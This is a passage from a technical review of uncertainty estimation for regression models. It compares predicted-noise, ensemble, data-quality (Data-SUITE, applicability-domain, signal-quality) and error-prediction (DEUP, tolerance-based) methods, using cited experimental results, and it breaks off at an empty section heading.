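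Cervera and colleagues found that predicted uncertainty can rise or fall outside the training range. They trained a mean-and-variance network on 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³, with x between −4 and 4, and its uncertainty rose outside that range, which would help detect unfamiliar inputs. But when they trained a normalizing flow, a model that can output distributions of almost any shape, on data with two possible outcomes per input, its uncertainty was lowest outside the training range. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, quote a 2022 study by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori in which regression models instead gave constant variances on out-of-distribution inputs.

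Predicted variance can be far too small even in a gap inside the training range. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, trained an ensemble of five networks on 100,000 points from a cosine curve, leaving out all inputs between 0.35 and 0.65. Inside the gap, the true curve rises from about 0.2 at the edges to 1.5 in the middle. The ensemble's total variance, which includes the disagreement between members, grew somewhat there but not nearly enough. Its average negative log-likelihood on test data was 36.4, against −1.6 for the true distribution. If the test points were spread evenly and the ensemble did well outside the gap, typical errors inside it were about 16 predicted standard deviations.

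### When predicted noise misleads, and when it is the right signal

A detector that uses predicted noise will flag noisy regions even where the predicted mean could not be better. At x = 0.9 in the sine example of Jiménez and colleagues, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.81. With a tolerance of 1, even a perfect model fails there about one time in five. The detector would flag all of the model's predictions, including the roughly four in five that are within the tolerance.

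Whether such a flag is useful depends on what is done with the flagged input. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea et al., 2024) gives the example of an image classifier that can hand difficult cases to a person. The person may well recognise an object that is clearly visible but new to the model. If the object is hidden, the person can't see it either, and the remedy is to take another picture.

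The same detector will accept an unfamiliar input if the predicted variance happens to be low there, as in the example where it fell to 0.0006. This is the more dangerous mistake, because the predicted mean is also an extrapolation and may be far off.

Predicted noise is the right signal when the inputs are familiar and the user cares about the total error. A supplier deciding how much gas to hold in reserve needs to know how far off the demand forecast may be, whatever the reason. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) tested this use on two large models that predict molecular energies, UMA and AllScAIP. They fitted a variance output on held-out molecules and tested it on others from the same collection. Discarding the predictions with the highest predicted variance reduced the average error almost as fast as discarding those with the largest actual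 errors.

### Training problems and remedies

Overfitting shrinks the predicted variance, whereas bias inflates it. A network with enough capacity can fit every training value, including the noise, so its training errors and predicted variances approach zero. Jordahn and colleagues found that mean-and-variance networks trained in the usual way gave extremely poor uncertainty estimates on test data for this reason, although they often still ranked the inputs correctly. Multiplying all the variances by one constant, fitted on held-out data, largely corrected their scale. An alarm that uses only the ranking may therefore still work, but intervals computed from the raw variances will be far too narrow.

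The Gaussian loss can also stop a network from learning the hard parts of a function. The gradient for the mean is the error divided by the predicted variance. Once the variance matches the squared error, this is one divided by the error, so an example with an error of 0.01 has a gradient 20 times as large as one with an error of 0.2. Under squared loss, the example with the larger error has the larger gradient, by the same factor. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed the effect on a simple sine wave with almost no noise. Squared loss reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, part of the wave was still badly fitted after ten million updates, and the network treated the misfit as noise. On a task of predicting how an object slides when pushed, the neglected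 examples were the most important ones, because they captured the physical interactions.

Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β), which the training step treats as a fixed weight. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary loss, and setting it to 1 trains the mean exactly as squared loss would. They recommend 0.5 as a starting point. In the sliding task, this setting cut the typical error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, slightly better than squared loss at 0.0068. Squared loss was still the safest choice for accuracy alone. It was best or statistically tied for best on all 12 standard data sets they tried, compared with seven for β = 0.5 and five for the ordinary loss.

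Jordahn and colleagues saw little sign of this problem. In their experiments the ordinary loss gave accurate means as long as training continued until the mean had converged, and they suspect that others stopped training too early. But early stopping can't explain why the fit to a sine wave was still wrong after ten million updates. Network size may partly explain the different results, because Seitzer and colleagues got better fits from larger networks and Jordahn and colleagues studied only models with more than enough capacity.

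Other remedies separate the mean and variance outputs. According to *CAAL* (2026), the "Faithful" method prevents the variance part of the loss from changing the mean or the layers that both outputs share. Those layers may then discard information that matters only for the noise, such as an input that affects the noise but not the mean. Jordahn and colleagues therefore fit the variance after the mean, on held-out data, using the network's intermediate layers as well as the last one. For one energy target in QM9, a collection of small molecules, the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was −3.46 with their method, −2.93 with the ordinary loss and −2.32 with Faithful, while the mean errors were similar. On a related target, their method beat the alternatives with as few as 200 held-out molecules.

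Another option is to have the network output the mean divided by the variance, and the negative inverse of the variance. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports that this natural parametrization makes training more stable but can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise.

None of these changes stops bias from entering the noise estimate. For example, the weight in β-NLL multiplies the whole loss at an input, so the best variance for a given mean is still v + b². The changes improve the noise estimate only as far as they make the mean more accurate.

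### Do the two estimates measure different things?

Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic estimates is pointless if the two always rise and fall together. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found that they came close to doing so in image classification. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that they could test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They estimated that the data alone made a correlation of no more than 0.45 unavoidable, and concluded that the methods had failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

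de Jong and colleagues reply that correlation alone can't show this. If the true quantities are correlated in a data set, accurate estimates of them must be too. There is a simple reason to expect such a correlation in regression. The average of n observations with noise variance v has a variance of v/n. With 25 observations, the uncertainty about the mean is 0.04 where the noise variance is 1, and only 0.0004 where it is 0.01. Noisy regions are harder to learn, so they have more of both kinds of uncertainty.

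de Jong and colleagues propose changing one quantity while holding the other fixed. More training data should lower the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric one alone, but in their classification experiments the aleatoric estimate usually rose. When they shuffled some of the labels to add noise, a method that splits the variance as in regression raised its epistemic estimate as well. The split was therefore faulty by a test that doesn't rely on the correlation.

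Direct checks in regression are rare because, as *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes, the usual data sets don't include the true noise level. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the inputs of 13 real data sets and generated new targets from known random functions with known noise. They could then compute how much the functions that were still plausible given the training data varied at each input. The rank correlation between this variance and the true noise averaged 0.42.

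The table shows how the correlation between some methods' estimates compares with the true correlation under two definitions of epistemic uncertainty. The first is the variance of the plausible functions. The second, the expected regret, is that variance plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and the average of those functions.

| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Excess over the truth, variance definition | Excess over the truth, regret definition |
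|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Evidential regression | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| NGBoost-NIG (decision trees) | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

The deep ensemble's estimates were slightly less correlated than the true quantities under the variance definition and somewhat too correlated under the regret definition. The latter is expected if the ensemble's disagreement doesn't capture its bias. For evidential regression, the formulas tend to produce a high correlation. The epistemic estimate is the aleatoric one divided by ν, so the two rank inputs identically whenever ν hardly varies. NGBoost-NIG appears to use the same form of output, which would explain its perfect correlation. The natural parametrization also has a drawback here, since it raised the deep ensemble's correlation from 0.36 to 0.53.

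A low correlation does not prove success either. *HybridFlow* (2025) treats values near zero as ideal in its tests on three regression data sets, but two independent sets of random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. In experiments by Wizgall and colleagues, the methods with the least excess correlation did not produce the most accurate estimates. The aleatoric estimates were generally more accurate than the epistemic ones, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.86 with the true noise, while the epistemic estimates had correlations of 0.16 to 0.69 with their targets.

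## Data-quality scores that ignore the task

Ensemble disagreement and predicted noise both come from models trained to predict the target, but a data-quality score can be computed before any predictive model exists.

*Data-SUITE* (Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) proposed such a score for tabular data, like patient records with one column per measurement. The score is meant to find inputs that differ from the training data but are not necessarily OOD, such as patients from a small subgroup. The method compresses each input, predicts every feature from the compressed version, and checks whether the recorded value fits the prediction.

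### How Data-SUITE scores an input

The first step doubles the training set with synthetic examples drawn from a copula, which models how features vary together separately from each feature's distribution. One converts every value to its percentile within its column, models the dependence between the percentiles, draws new sets of percentiles and converts them back to ordinary values. Seedat and colleagues use a vine copula, which builds the joint dependence from two-feature models and needs 45 of them for ten features.

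Principal component analysis (PCA) then compresses the data by finding the directions along which the standardised features vary most and describing each input by its position along them. It keeps half as many directions as there are features, so it represents ten features with five numbers. This works only to the extent that an input's features depend on one another as they did in training.

For each feature i, a decision tree gᵢ learns to rebuild the value xᵢ from the compressed input. A second model, σᵢ, learns how large the rebuilding error usually is for inputs of that kind. Conformal prediction turns the pair into an interval. The non-conformity score of each calibration example is its rebuilding error divided by the predicted size of that error,

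|xᵢ − gᵢ| / σᵢ

and ε is the cutoff that conformal prediction sets on these scores for 95% coverage. The interval for a new input runs from gᵢ − εσᵢ to gᵢ + εσᵢ, so it is wide where values are hard to rebuild and narrow where they are easy.

For example, suppose the weight predicted from a patient's compressed record is 70 kg, the usual error is 4 kg, and ε is 2.5. The interval is then 60 to 80 kg. A recorded weight of 95 kg falls outside it because it doesn't fit the rest of the record, whether or not 95 kg is unusual in itself.

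Inconsistency is the share of features whose recorded values lie outside their intervals, and the method flags an input when this share exceeds 0.5. Feature uncertainty is the width of each interval divided by that feature's full range, averaged over all features. If weights in the data range from 40 to 140 kg, the interval above has a relative width of 0.2. Widening an interval raises feature uncertainty but can lower inconsistency, because the recorded value is more likely to fall inside.

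Conformal prediction guarantees 95% coverage for the value of each feature, but guarantees nothing about errors in the target. The guarantee also requires new inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, many of which are synthetic, so it depends on how well the copula fits. In simulations, the intervals contained the true feature values 95–97% of the time even when up to half the test inputs had been perturbed. The theory doesn't guarantee this coverage, because perturbed inputs are not exchangeable with clean ones.

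### The case for leaving the model out

A score that needs no predictive model can help people understand their data even if they never train one. Seedat and colleagues compared prostate cancer patients in the United States and Britain. Overall, levels of PSA, a blood marker, looked alike in the two countries, but the British patients with the most uncertain records had clearly different levels from the most similar American patients. A hospital could use such a score to decide which records to collect next.

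Using the score as a failure warning requires a stronger argument. Seedat and colleagues reason that because the intervals depend only on the training data, the inputs they flag are likely to cause problems for any model trained on those data. To support this, they repeated their tests on real data with four classifiers. Data-SUITE ranked first most consistently, while the ranks of the other methods changed with the classifier.

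The argument assumes that errors come from odd features and that most models rely on the same features. The Dubai storm is a counterexample, because two weather models forecast it well and a third did not.

Seedat and colleagues also argue that most methods for predictive uncertainty lack a coverage guarantee. Conformal prediction can provide the same guarantee for the target itself, so their argument does not justify leaving out the model.

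### The synthetic regression test

The paper's regression test uses three features drawn from a joint normal distribution. A linear regression trained on 1,000 clean examples predicts the third feature from the other two. Seedat and colleagues added noise to some of the 1,000 test inputs and computed the mean squared error on the 100 rated most certain. With noise added to half the inputs, the error was 0.889 on the whole test set and 0.197 on the 100 inputs that Data-SUITE rated most certain. The error was 0.068 on clean data and 2.322 on the inputs flagged as inconsistent.

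They also ran five standard methods in two versions. The data-based version estimates uncertainty about the features X₁ and X₂, while the model-based version estimates uncertainty about the target X₃. Each cell gives the error on the 100 most certain inputs, with the data-based version first:

| Method | 10% perturbed | 25% perturbed | 50% perturbed | 50% perturbed, weaker noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
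| Bayesian neural network | 0.192 / 0.208 | 0.216 / 0.220 | 0.704 / 0.692 | 0.173 / 0.195 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.125 / 0.143 | 0.311 / 0.226 | 0.565 / 0.625 | 0.204 / 0.257 |
| Gaussian process | 0.112 / 0.147 | 0.153 / 0.472 | 0.296 / 0.584 | 0.158 / 0.237 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.173 / 0.206 | 0.391 / 0.255 | 0.692 / 0.684 | 0.201 / 0.213 |
| Quantile regression | 0.116 / 0.187 | 0.228 / 0.477 | 0.635 / 0.671 | 0.193 / 0.223 |
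| Data-SUITE (data-based only) | 0.069 | 0.122 | 0.197 | 0.104 |
| All test inputs | 0.222 | 0.513 | 0.889 | 0.275 |

The data-based version had the lower error in 16 of the 20 comparisons, but the size of the advantage varied a lot. The two largest gaps were both for the Gaussian process. The model-based version did slightly better for the Bayesian network and dropout with half the inputs perturbed, and clearly better for the ensemble and dropout with a quarter perturbed.

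The model-based methods may also have been at a disadvantage. All the errors in the table seem to come from the same linear regression. If so, the uncertainty estimates come from different models than the one whose errors were measured.

More importantly, perturbing features favours a detector of odd features, because the test creates its failures by making the features odd. The covariance matrix in the paper even shows how much each feature matters. It implies that the best prediction of X₃ changes by −0.617 for each unit of X₁ and by only −0.036 for each unit of X₂. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 in both features then adds

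4 × (0.617² + 0.036²) ≈ 1.53

to the expected squared error of a perturbed input. With half the inputs perturbed, the average error should be about 0.83, reasonably close to the reported 0.889. (The paper calls 2 the variance of the noise, but its results fit a standard deviation of 2 much better.) All but about 0.005 of the added error comes from X₁. If the researchers had perturbed only X₂, the expected error on the perturbed inputs would have risen from 0.069 to just 0.074, but X₂ would have looked as odd as before.

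Most of Data-SUITE's success in this test depends on the compression. With half the inputs perturbed, the conformal step applied to the raw features gave an error of 0.846, hardly better than picking 100 inputs at random, and the copula alone gave 0.451. The conformal step probably does poorly on raw features because the regressor can copy the value it is supposed to predict, so no input looks unusual.

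### Tests on real data

The three real data sets all involve classification, so they provide only indirect evidence about regression. In the first, a model trained on American prostate cancer patients predicts which British patients will die. The other two tasks are to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 and whether the price of electricity will rise or fall. Seedat and colleagues measured how much more accurate the model was on the inputs each method rated most certain than on those it rated most uncertain, averaged over groups of different sizes. Data-SUITE had the largest gap on all three tasks, at 0.11, 0.64 and 0.26, compared with 0.08, 0.56 and 0.15 for the best alternatives.

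The income result may have less to do with data quality than it seems. The typical person in the certain group was young and single, while in the uncertain group they were older and married. Presumably few young single people earned over $50,000, so a classifier would classify most of them correctly however well their records fitted the training data.

The inputs flagged by Data-SUITE overlapped by only 1–18% with those flagged by four OOD and outlier detectors. Seedat and colleagues conclude that the inputs Data-SUITE flagged are unlikely to be OOD. But the overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how many inputs each detector flagged, since a detector that picked 10% of inputs at random would also overlap by about 10%. Still, a user who replaced one of these detectors with Data-SUITE would get largely different warnings.

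### One feature that matters, six that do not

Suppose a model estimates the price of a flat from ten recorded features, but only the floor area has much effect on its estimate. For one flat, a clerk types 800 square metres instead of 80. One feature in ten lies outside its interval, so the inconsistency is 0.1 and the method misses the failure, although the estimated price is several times too high. Another flat has the correct floor area but comes from an agency that fills in six unimportant fields in its own way, which puts their values outside their intervals. Its inconsistency is 0.6, so the method raises a false alarm, although the estimate is accurate.

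A lower threshold would not solve this. To catch the first flat, the threshold would have to be below 0.1, so that a single feature outside its interval is enough. About 5% of ordinary values fall outside each interval. If this happened independently for each of the ten features, the method would flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, of ordinary flats. Averaging weakens the feature uncertainty score in a similar way. If the relative width of one interval rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and the other nine stay at 0.1, the average rises only to 0.18.

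The example is simplified. In Data-SUITE, all the features share one compressed representation, so a wildly wrong floor area would also shift the predictions for some other features and could push those features outside their intervals. But the number of features affected depends on the correlations between them, not on how much each one matters for the price.

Suppose prices fall by a third while the flats stay the same. Every feature still lies within its interval, so both scores are unchanged, but a previously accurate model now overestimates every price by 50%. This is a concept shift, and no check of the inputs alone can detect it. Seedat and colleagues report that in the electricity data, their method gave high uncertainty to a later period in which the relation between inputs and target had probably changed. But the inputs had changed too in that period, with higher prices, lower demand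 and more electricity moving between states.

### Reconstruction error, distance and density

Seedat and colleagues compare their method with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an input and rebuild it. The distance between the input and the rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, can serve as a simple data-quality score.

Suppose two standardised features were nearly equal throughout training, and PCA keeps a single direction. PCA then replaces both values with their average. The input (1, −1) becomes (0, 0), with a squared reconstruction error of 2, so the score detects that the two features differ, even though each value is ordinary on its own. But PCA reconstructs (10, 10) with no error, although both values are ten standard deviations from the mean. Data-SUITE should do better on such an input because a decision tree can't predict a value outside the range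 of its training data.

Another simple score is the distance to the nearest training input, or to the fifth nearest, which can detect both of these inputs. Leverage instead measures the distance from the centre of the data while taking account of the spread and correlation of the features. It is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

where X holds the training inputs. In ordinary linear regression with constant noise, h times the noise variance is exactly the variance of the prediction over repeated training samples. A score computed only from the inputs is then the right measure of this part of the epistemic uncertainty, though it still leaves out any bias.

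In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every training input and adds up the bumps, so that low density marks an unfamiliar input. They note that distance to the nearest training input doesn't distinguish a point near one isolated example from a point equally near many. Another common approach is to accept everything within the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the data, but if the training inputs form a ring, this includes the empty middle.

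Schultz and colleagues tested the density score on four materials datasets and one synthetic dataset. Inputs with low density generally had larger errors and less accurate uncertainty estimates. The density doesn't depend on the target, but they used prediction errors to choose the cutoff.

Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, compared scores that use only the inputs with scores that use a model. They trained several kinds of regressors on five public data sets, sorted the test inputs by each score, and measured how many they could accept before the average error passed a set limit. The acceptance rates, in percent and averaged over the regressors, were:

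| Score | California housing | Boston housing | Building energy | Abalone | Wine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | 48 | 68 | 75 | 67 | 53 | 62 |
| Leverage | 68 | 60 | 27 | 58 | 27 | 48 |
| Distance to fifth-nearest input | 36 | 72 | 30 | 54 | 40 | 46 |
| Cosine distance | 5 | 10 | 62 | 5 | 32 | 23 |

Ensemble spread was the best score on average, but leverage beat it on the California data and distance beat it slightly on the Boston data. When a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty was used to decide which predictions to accept, it allowed an average of 45% of other models' predictions and 68% of the network's own. Part of that gap may reflect the network's accuracy, because a more accurate model can have more predictions accepted before it exceeds the error limit. Still, the gap supports the suspicion that the model-based methods were at a disadvantage in the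 Data-SUITE test.

Khurshid and colleagues split each data set at random, so their test inputs came from the same distribution as the training data. We therefore can't tell from their results which score is better on unfamiliar inputs.

### Signal-quality indices

Sensor data allow more specific checks. Photoplethysmography measures the pulse with light, and each heartbeat produces a wave in the signal. If part of the waveform is lost, software can miscount the peaks and get the heart rate wrong. *Photoplethysmogram Analysis and Applications* explains that analysts therefore usually compute a signal-quality index before doing any other analysis.

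Elgendi (2016), in *Optimal Signal Quality Index for Photoplethysmogram Signals*, tested eight quality indices, including skewness, entropy and the agreement between detectors of the main wave. He compared them with human judgements of 106 one-minute recordings, not with error in the heart rate. McLean, Weaver and colleagues (2023), in *A Sliding Scale Signal Quality Metric of Photoplethysmography*, compared signal quality with the accuracy of the heart rate, using an electrocardiogram as the reference. They argue against a single quality threshold because the acceptable error differs between a clinical diagnosis and a population survey.

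Signal-quality indices often include knowledge of the task, even when they don't use the true value. *Frequency-Preserving Readout Design and Error Characterization for CWT-Based rPPG Heart-Rate Estimation* describes a model that estimates heart rate from videos of faces. Its quality score combines two features of each ten-second clip: how much the dominant frequency varies and how widely the signal's energy is spread over other frequencies. The researchers used the score to set aside roughly the worst 15% of clips. They chose both the features and the 15% cutoff after the fact and call the analysis exploratory.

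It makes sense to check the dominant frequency because in a good clip it is the heart rate. A change in the video's background might raise a general distance score but would barely affect a score based on that frequency. But a regular head movement could produce a clean rhythm that isn't the pulse, and the clip would then get a good quality score and a wrong heart rate.

### Weighting features by their importance

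For data without such an obvious physical check, the predictive model can show which features matter. Chemists have long defined an applicability domain for their models, the range of inputs on which they expect predictions to be reliable. Some of their methods use prediction errors to decide which features to consider. Schultz and colleagues describe one that ranks features by how much they reduce the error and sets a threshold for each. However, the same input can be inside or outside the domain depending on how many features are included.

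Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a weighted distance for environmental maps. They standardise the features and multiply each by its importance, which is the increase in the model's squared error when one shuffles that feature's values. The dissimilarity index of a new location is then

distance to the nearest training point / average distance between training points

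with both distances computed in the weighted space. To set the threshold, they divide the training data into the groups used for cross-validation and compute the index of each training point relative to the nearest point in another group. The cutoff is the 95th percentile of these values. Below the cutoff, the error should on average match the cross-validation error.

In the flat example, suppose each odd value is four standard deviations from the nearest training flat. Without weights, the flat with the wrong floor area is at a distance of 4, while the flat with six odd but unimportant fields is at √6 × 4, or about 9.8. If the floor area has an importance of 1 and each of the other features 0.01, the distances become 4 and 0.098, which corrects both mistakes.

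The gain from weighting was smaller in an actual test. Meyer and Pebesma simulated a variable across Europe from climate data and trained a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on 50 locations. The correlation between the index and the true error was 0.71 with weights and 0.62 without. The typical error was 0.07 inside the area the method accepted and 0.38 outside it, compared with a cross-validation error of 0.08. Over 972 simulations, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average.

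The spread of the forest's trees did not match the pattern of errors on the European map. Khurshid and colleagues found ensemble spread the best score on average, but the models in the two tests failed for different reasons. On the European map, the simulated variable was a clear function of the climate data, so errors came mostly from climates missing from the training data, and decision trees all give constant predictions beyond the data. Random splits leave few such gaps. Meyer and Pebesma expect their index to track errors less well when the features predict the target poorly. They also warn that a high index means the model hasn't been tested in such conditions, and its error there may still be low.

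Importance weights can also make a risky input look familiar, because a feature's importance depends on how much it varied in training. If nearly all the training flats were in the same city, shuffling the city column would hardly change the model's error, so the city would get almost no weight. A flat in another city would then count as familiar, although its location could greatly change the price, whereas an unweighted distance would flag it. Meyer and Pebesma suggest that experts could set the weights before any modelling, which could help here. Weights can't correct for concept shift, because the method assumes that the relation learned in training still holds at the new location.

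The method originally used only the nearest training point, so one isolated example could make all the inputs around it look familiar. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training points within the threshold distance of a new input.

### Which corruption raises which signal

A quality score can measure corruption accurately without predicting errors. In *CLSP-REQA*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts epileptic seizures from electrical recordings of the brain and gives each ten-second window a quality score. They added six kinds of interference to clean recordings, including muscle noise, mains hum and slow drift. The score fell as each kind got stronger, with rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.80. On ordinary recordings, the score correlated at 0.67 with an independent quality index.

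The score's correlation with the predicted seizure probability was only 0.04, and with the true label 0.03. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the score measures quality and doesn't just duplicate the prediction. That seems right, but these tests don't show whether predictions are wrong more often when quality is low. It is also unclear why the score tracks quality, since the training loss applies only to the seizure probability.

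Scott, Luo and Ho (2026), in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, compared corruption of the input with corruption of the label. They trained image classifiers by federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In some runs, certain participants had 20–60% of their labels replaced with random wrong ones. In others, the same share of their images had noise added. The researchers then measured how well each signal separated corrupted examples from clean ones belonging to the same participant. The table shows the AUROC on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and SVHN:

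| Signal | Wrong labels, CIFAR-10 | Wrong labels, SVHN | Noisy images, CIFAR-10 | Noisy images, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned variance (aleatoric) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Expected entropy (aleatoric) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Variance across dropout passes (epistemic) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Mutual information across dropout passes (epistemic) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
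| Loss on the supplied label | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

All four uncertainty estimates were no better than chance at finding wrong labels, because the images themselves were normal. Most of them responded to noisy images, but in SVHN the learned variance was usually lower for noisy images, and the researchers could not explain why.

The uncertainty estimates missed the wrong labels, which in the worst case cut accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 69.7% to 31.1%. The noisy images, which they did detect, slightly improved accuracy, perhaps because they made the training data more varied. A user who removed the examples with the highest uncertainty would therefore have discarded mostly harmless ones.

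These are classification results with one level of image noise, but the point about labels applies even more directly to data-quality scores in regression, because a score computed only from an example's input does not depend on its target value.

The loss detected the wrong labels because it compares the prediction with the supplied label. It can therefore help clean training data, but it can't be computed for a new input whose true value is unknown. Even on training data, it became less reliable as wrong labels became more common. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC fell from 0.93 when two of the ten participants had 20% wrong labels to 0.70 when eight had 60%, probably because the model was learning the wrong labels.

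## Predicting the error directly and combining the two signals

Computing a model's loss requires the true value, which is unknown for a new input, but a second model can learn from labelled examples to predict the expected loss. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) proposed a general method of this kind, called direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP).

### A second model for the error

DEUP estimates the regret at each input, the avoidable part of the risk. It has four steps:

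1. Train the predictor f on the training data.
2. Compute its loss, for instance (y − f(x))², on each example in a held-out validation set.
3. Train an error predictor e(x) to predict these losses.
4. Subtract an estimate a(x) of the aleatoric uncertainty, which leaves u(x) = e(x) − a(x).

Suppose again that the noise variance at some input is 0.01 and the prediction is biased by 0.5. An ensemble whose members share the bias will not detect it. The held-out squared errors average 0.26, so if DEUP estimates both the squared error and the noise variance accurately, it returns 0.26 − 0.01 = 0.25, the squared bias.

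The subtraction works only if a(x) doesn't include the model's own error. A mean-and-variance network would predict a noise variance of 0.26 here, and subtracting that would leave a regret of zero. Lahlou and colleagues suggest estimating a(x) from repeated measurements instead. With two measurements of the same input, half their squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the noise variance, so values of 10 and 12 give an estimate of 2. In their test on a simulated function, some of the regret estimates were negative, because e(x) isn't constrained to be larger than a(x).

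When they have no repeated measurements, they set a(x) to zero, so the output estimates the whole risk. That is fine for someone who wants a warning of large errors from any cause.

They tested this version on a regression task, predicting how well pairs of cancer drugs work together against a line of prostate cancer cells. They used 40% of the 1,385 drug pairs for training, 30% for validation and 30% for testing. The correlation between the uncertainty and the size of the error was 0.47 for DEUP, 0.30 for an ensemble of three networks and 0.14 for Monte Carlo dropout. Intervals meant to contain 68% of the true values contained only 36% with DEUP and 11% with the ensemble. DEUP had an advantage on this second measure because its estimate included the noise, while the ensemble had learned only to predict means.

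### Errors from the right places

An error predictor is also a regressor, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs. If it is fitted only to validation flats in the same city as the training flats, it will learn that errors are small and may predict a small error for a flat in another city. Errors on the training data are even less useful for fitting it, because overfitting makes them too small.

The example that introduces DEUP shows how heavily its uncertainty estimates depend on the validation data. A Gaussian process trained on inputs from 0 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 2 badly underestimates its uncertainty between 0.5 and 1.5. DEUP gives much more reasonable values there, but it uses five additional labelled points to learn them.

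Without labels from the new region, one can imitate a shift. The procedure is to withhold part of the training data, train a new predictor on the rest, record its errors on the withheld part, and repeat with other parts. Lahlou and colleagues did this for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, withholding two of the ten classes at a time. They then tested the error predictor on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They also varied what the error predictor received as input: the image, its estimated density under the training data, the variance from an uncertainty method, and a flag for whether the image was in the training data. The rank correlations between predicted and actual loss were:

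| Input to the error predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.352 |
| Image, density and variance | 0.382 |
| Density and flag | 0.403 |
| Density and variance | 0.419 |
| Density, variance and flag | 0.426 |

The best version of DEUP was only modestly better than a deep ensemble's own uncertainty, which had a correlation of 0.381. The error predictor did worse when it was given the image as well as density and variance, possibly because low density and high variance mean much the same thing on any data set, while the visual patterns that went with errors on withheld animals and vehicles are of little use for predicting errors on house numbers.

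In some of their other experiments, the variance of a Gaussian process was the only input to the error predictor, so two inputs with the same variance always got the same predicted error. Such a predictor can correct the scale of the variance, but it can't pick out predictions that have low variance and a large error.

Simulated shifts help only if they resemble the real one. Withholding one district at a time may help the error predictor estimate errors for flats in a new district, but it won't help when all prices fall by a third.

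The problem is smaller where labels keep arriving, as in a search for the best chemical compound. The model predicts each new compound's value before the laboratory measures it, so every round adds an error on a compound it has not been trained on, at the edge of the explored region. DEUP was designed mainly for such searches. When a model runs for months without new labels, no new errors can be measured.

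### The probability of exceeding a tolerance

DEUP predicts the average loss, but a user with a fixed tolerance wants to know the probability that the error will exceed it. The two can rank inputs differently. Suppose the errors at one input are normally distributed with a bias of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and those at another have no bias and a standard deviation of 0.943. Both have an expected squared error of 0.89. With a tolerance of 1, the biased prediction fails 34% of the time and the unbiased one 29%. With a tolerance of 2, the order reverses, and they fail 0.8% and 3.4% of the time.

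In *Beyond the Norms*, Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) built a detector based on the probability that a model's error exceeds a given tolerance. They prove that the best possible detector flags an input when this probability is above a chosen cutoff. The simplest approximation is to estimate the distribution of true values at each input and calculate the probability from it.

The method adds a correction because such estimates are often inaccurate. For each input, it draws pairs of possible errors from the estimated distribution, passes each pair through a small neural network and averages the outputs. The network learns to give high values for training examples on which the regressor's error exceeded the tolerance and low values for the others.

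On eight standard data sets, the gains over the simple version were mostly small. At the middle of three tolerances, the AUROC rose from 81.1% to 83.5% for concrete strength and from 71.4% to 72.2% for power plant output, but fell from 81.9% to 81.7% for a robot arm. The tolerance had a much larger effect. On the wine data, the best detector had an AUROC of 95% at a tight tolerance, where 87% of predictions had errors above the limit. At a looser tolerance, where 47% did, its AUROC was 72%.

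An AUROC of 72% also means many false alarms. To catch 90% of the failures in the power plant data, the detector had to flag 67% of the good predictions. These were easy conditions, since each test set was a tenth of the same data set that supplied the training data. The correction learns from errors on the training data, which is risky for a regressor that overfits.

*Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) trains an ensemble of boosted decision trees to predict whether a classifier will be wrong. A high predicted probability of error suggests that the classifier is too simple for the task. Disagreement between the tree models, which measures the error predictor's own uncertainty, suggests that the input is unlike the training data. The method needs only the classifier's training data and its predictions.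 But the problem of shared errors recurs in the error predictor, because far from the data the tree models may agree with one another and all be wrong about the classifier.

### PAGER: anchors and residuals

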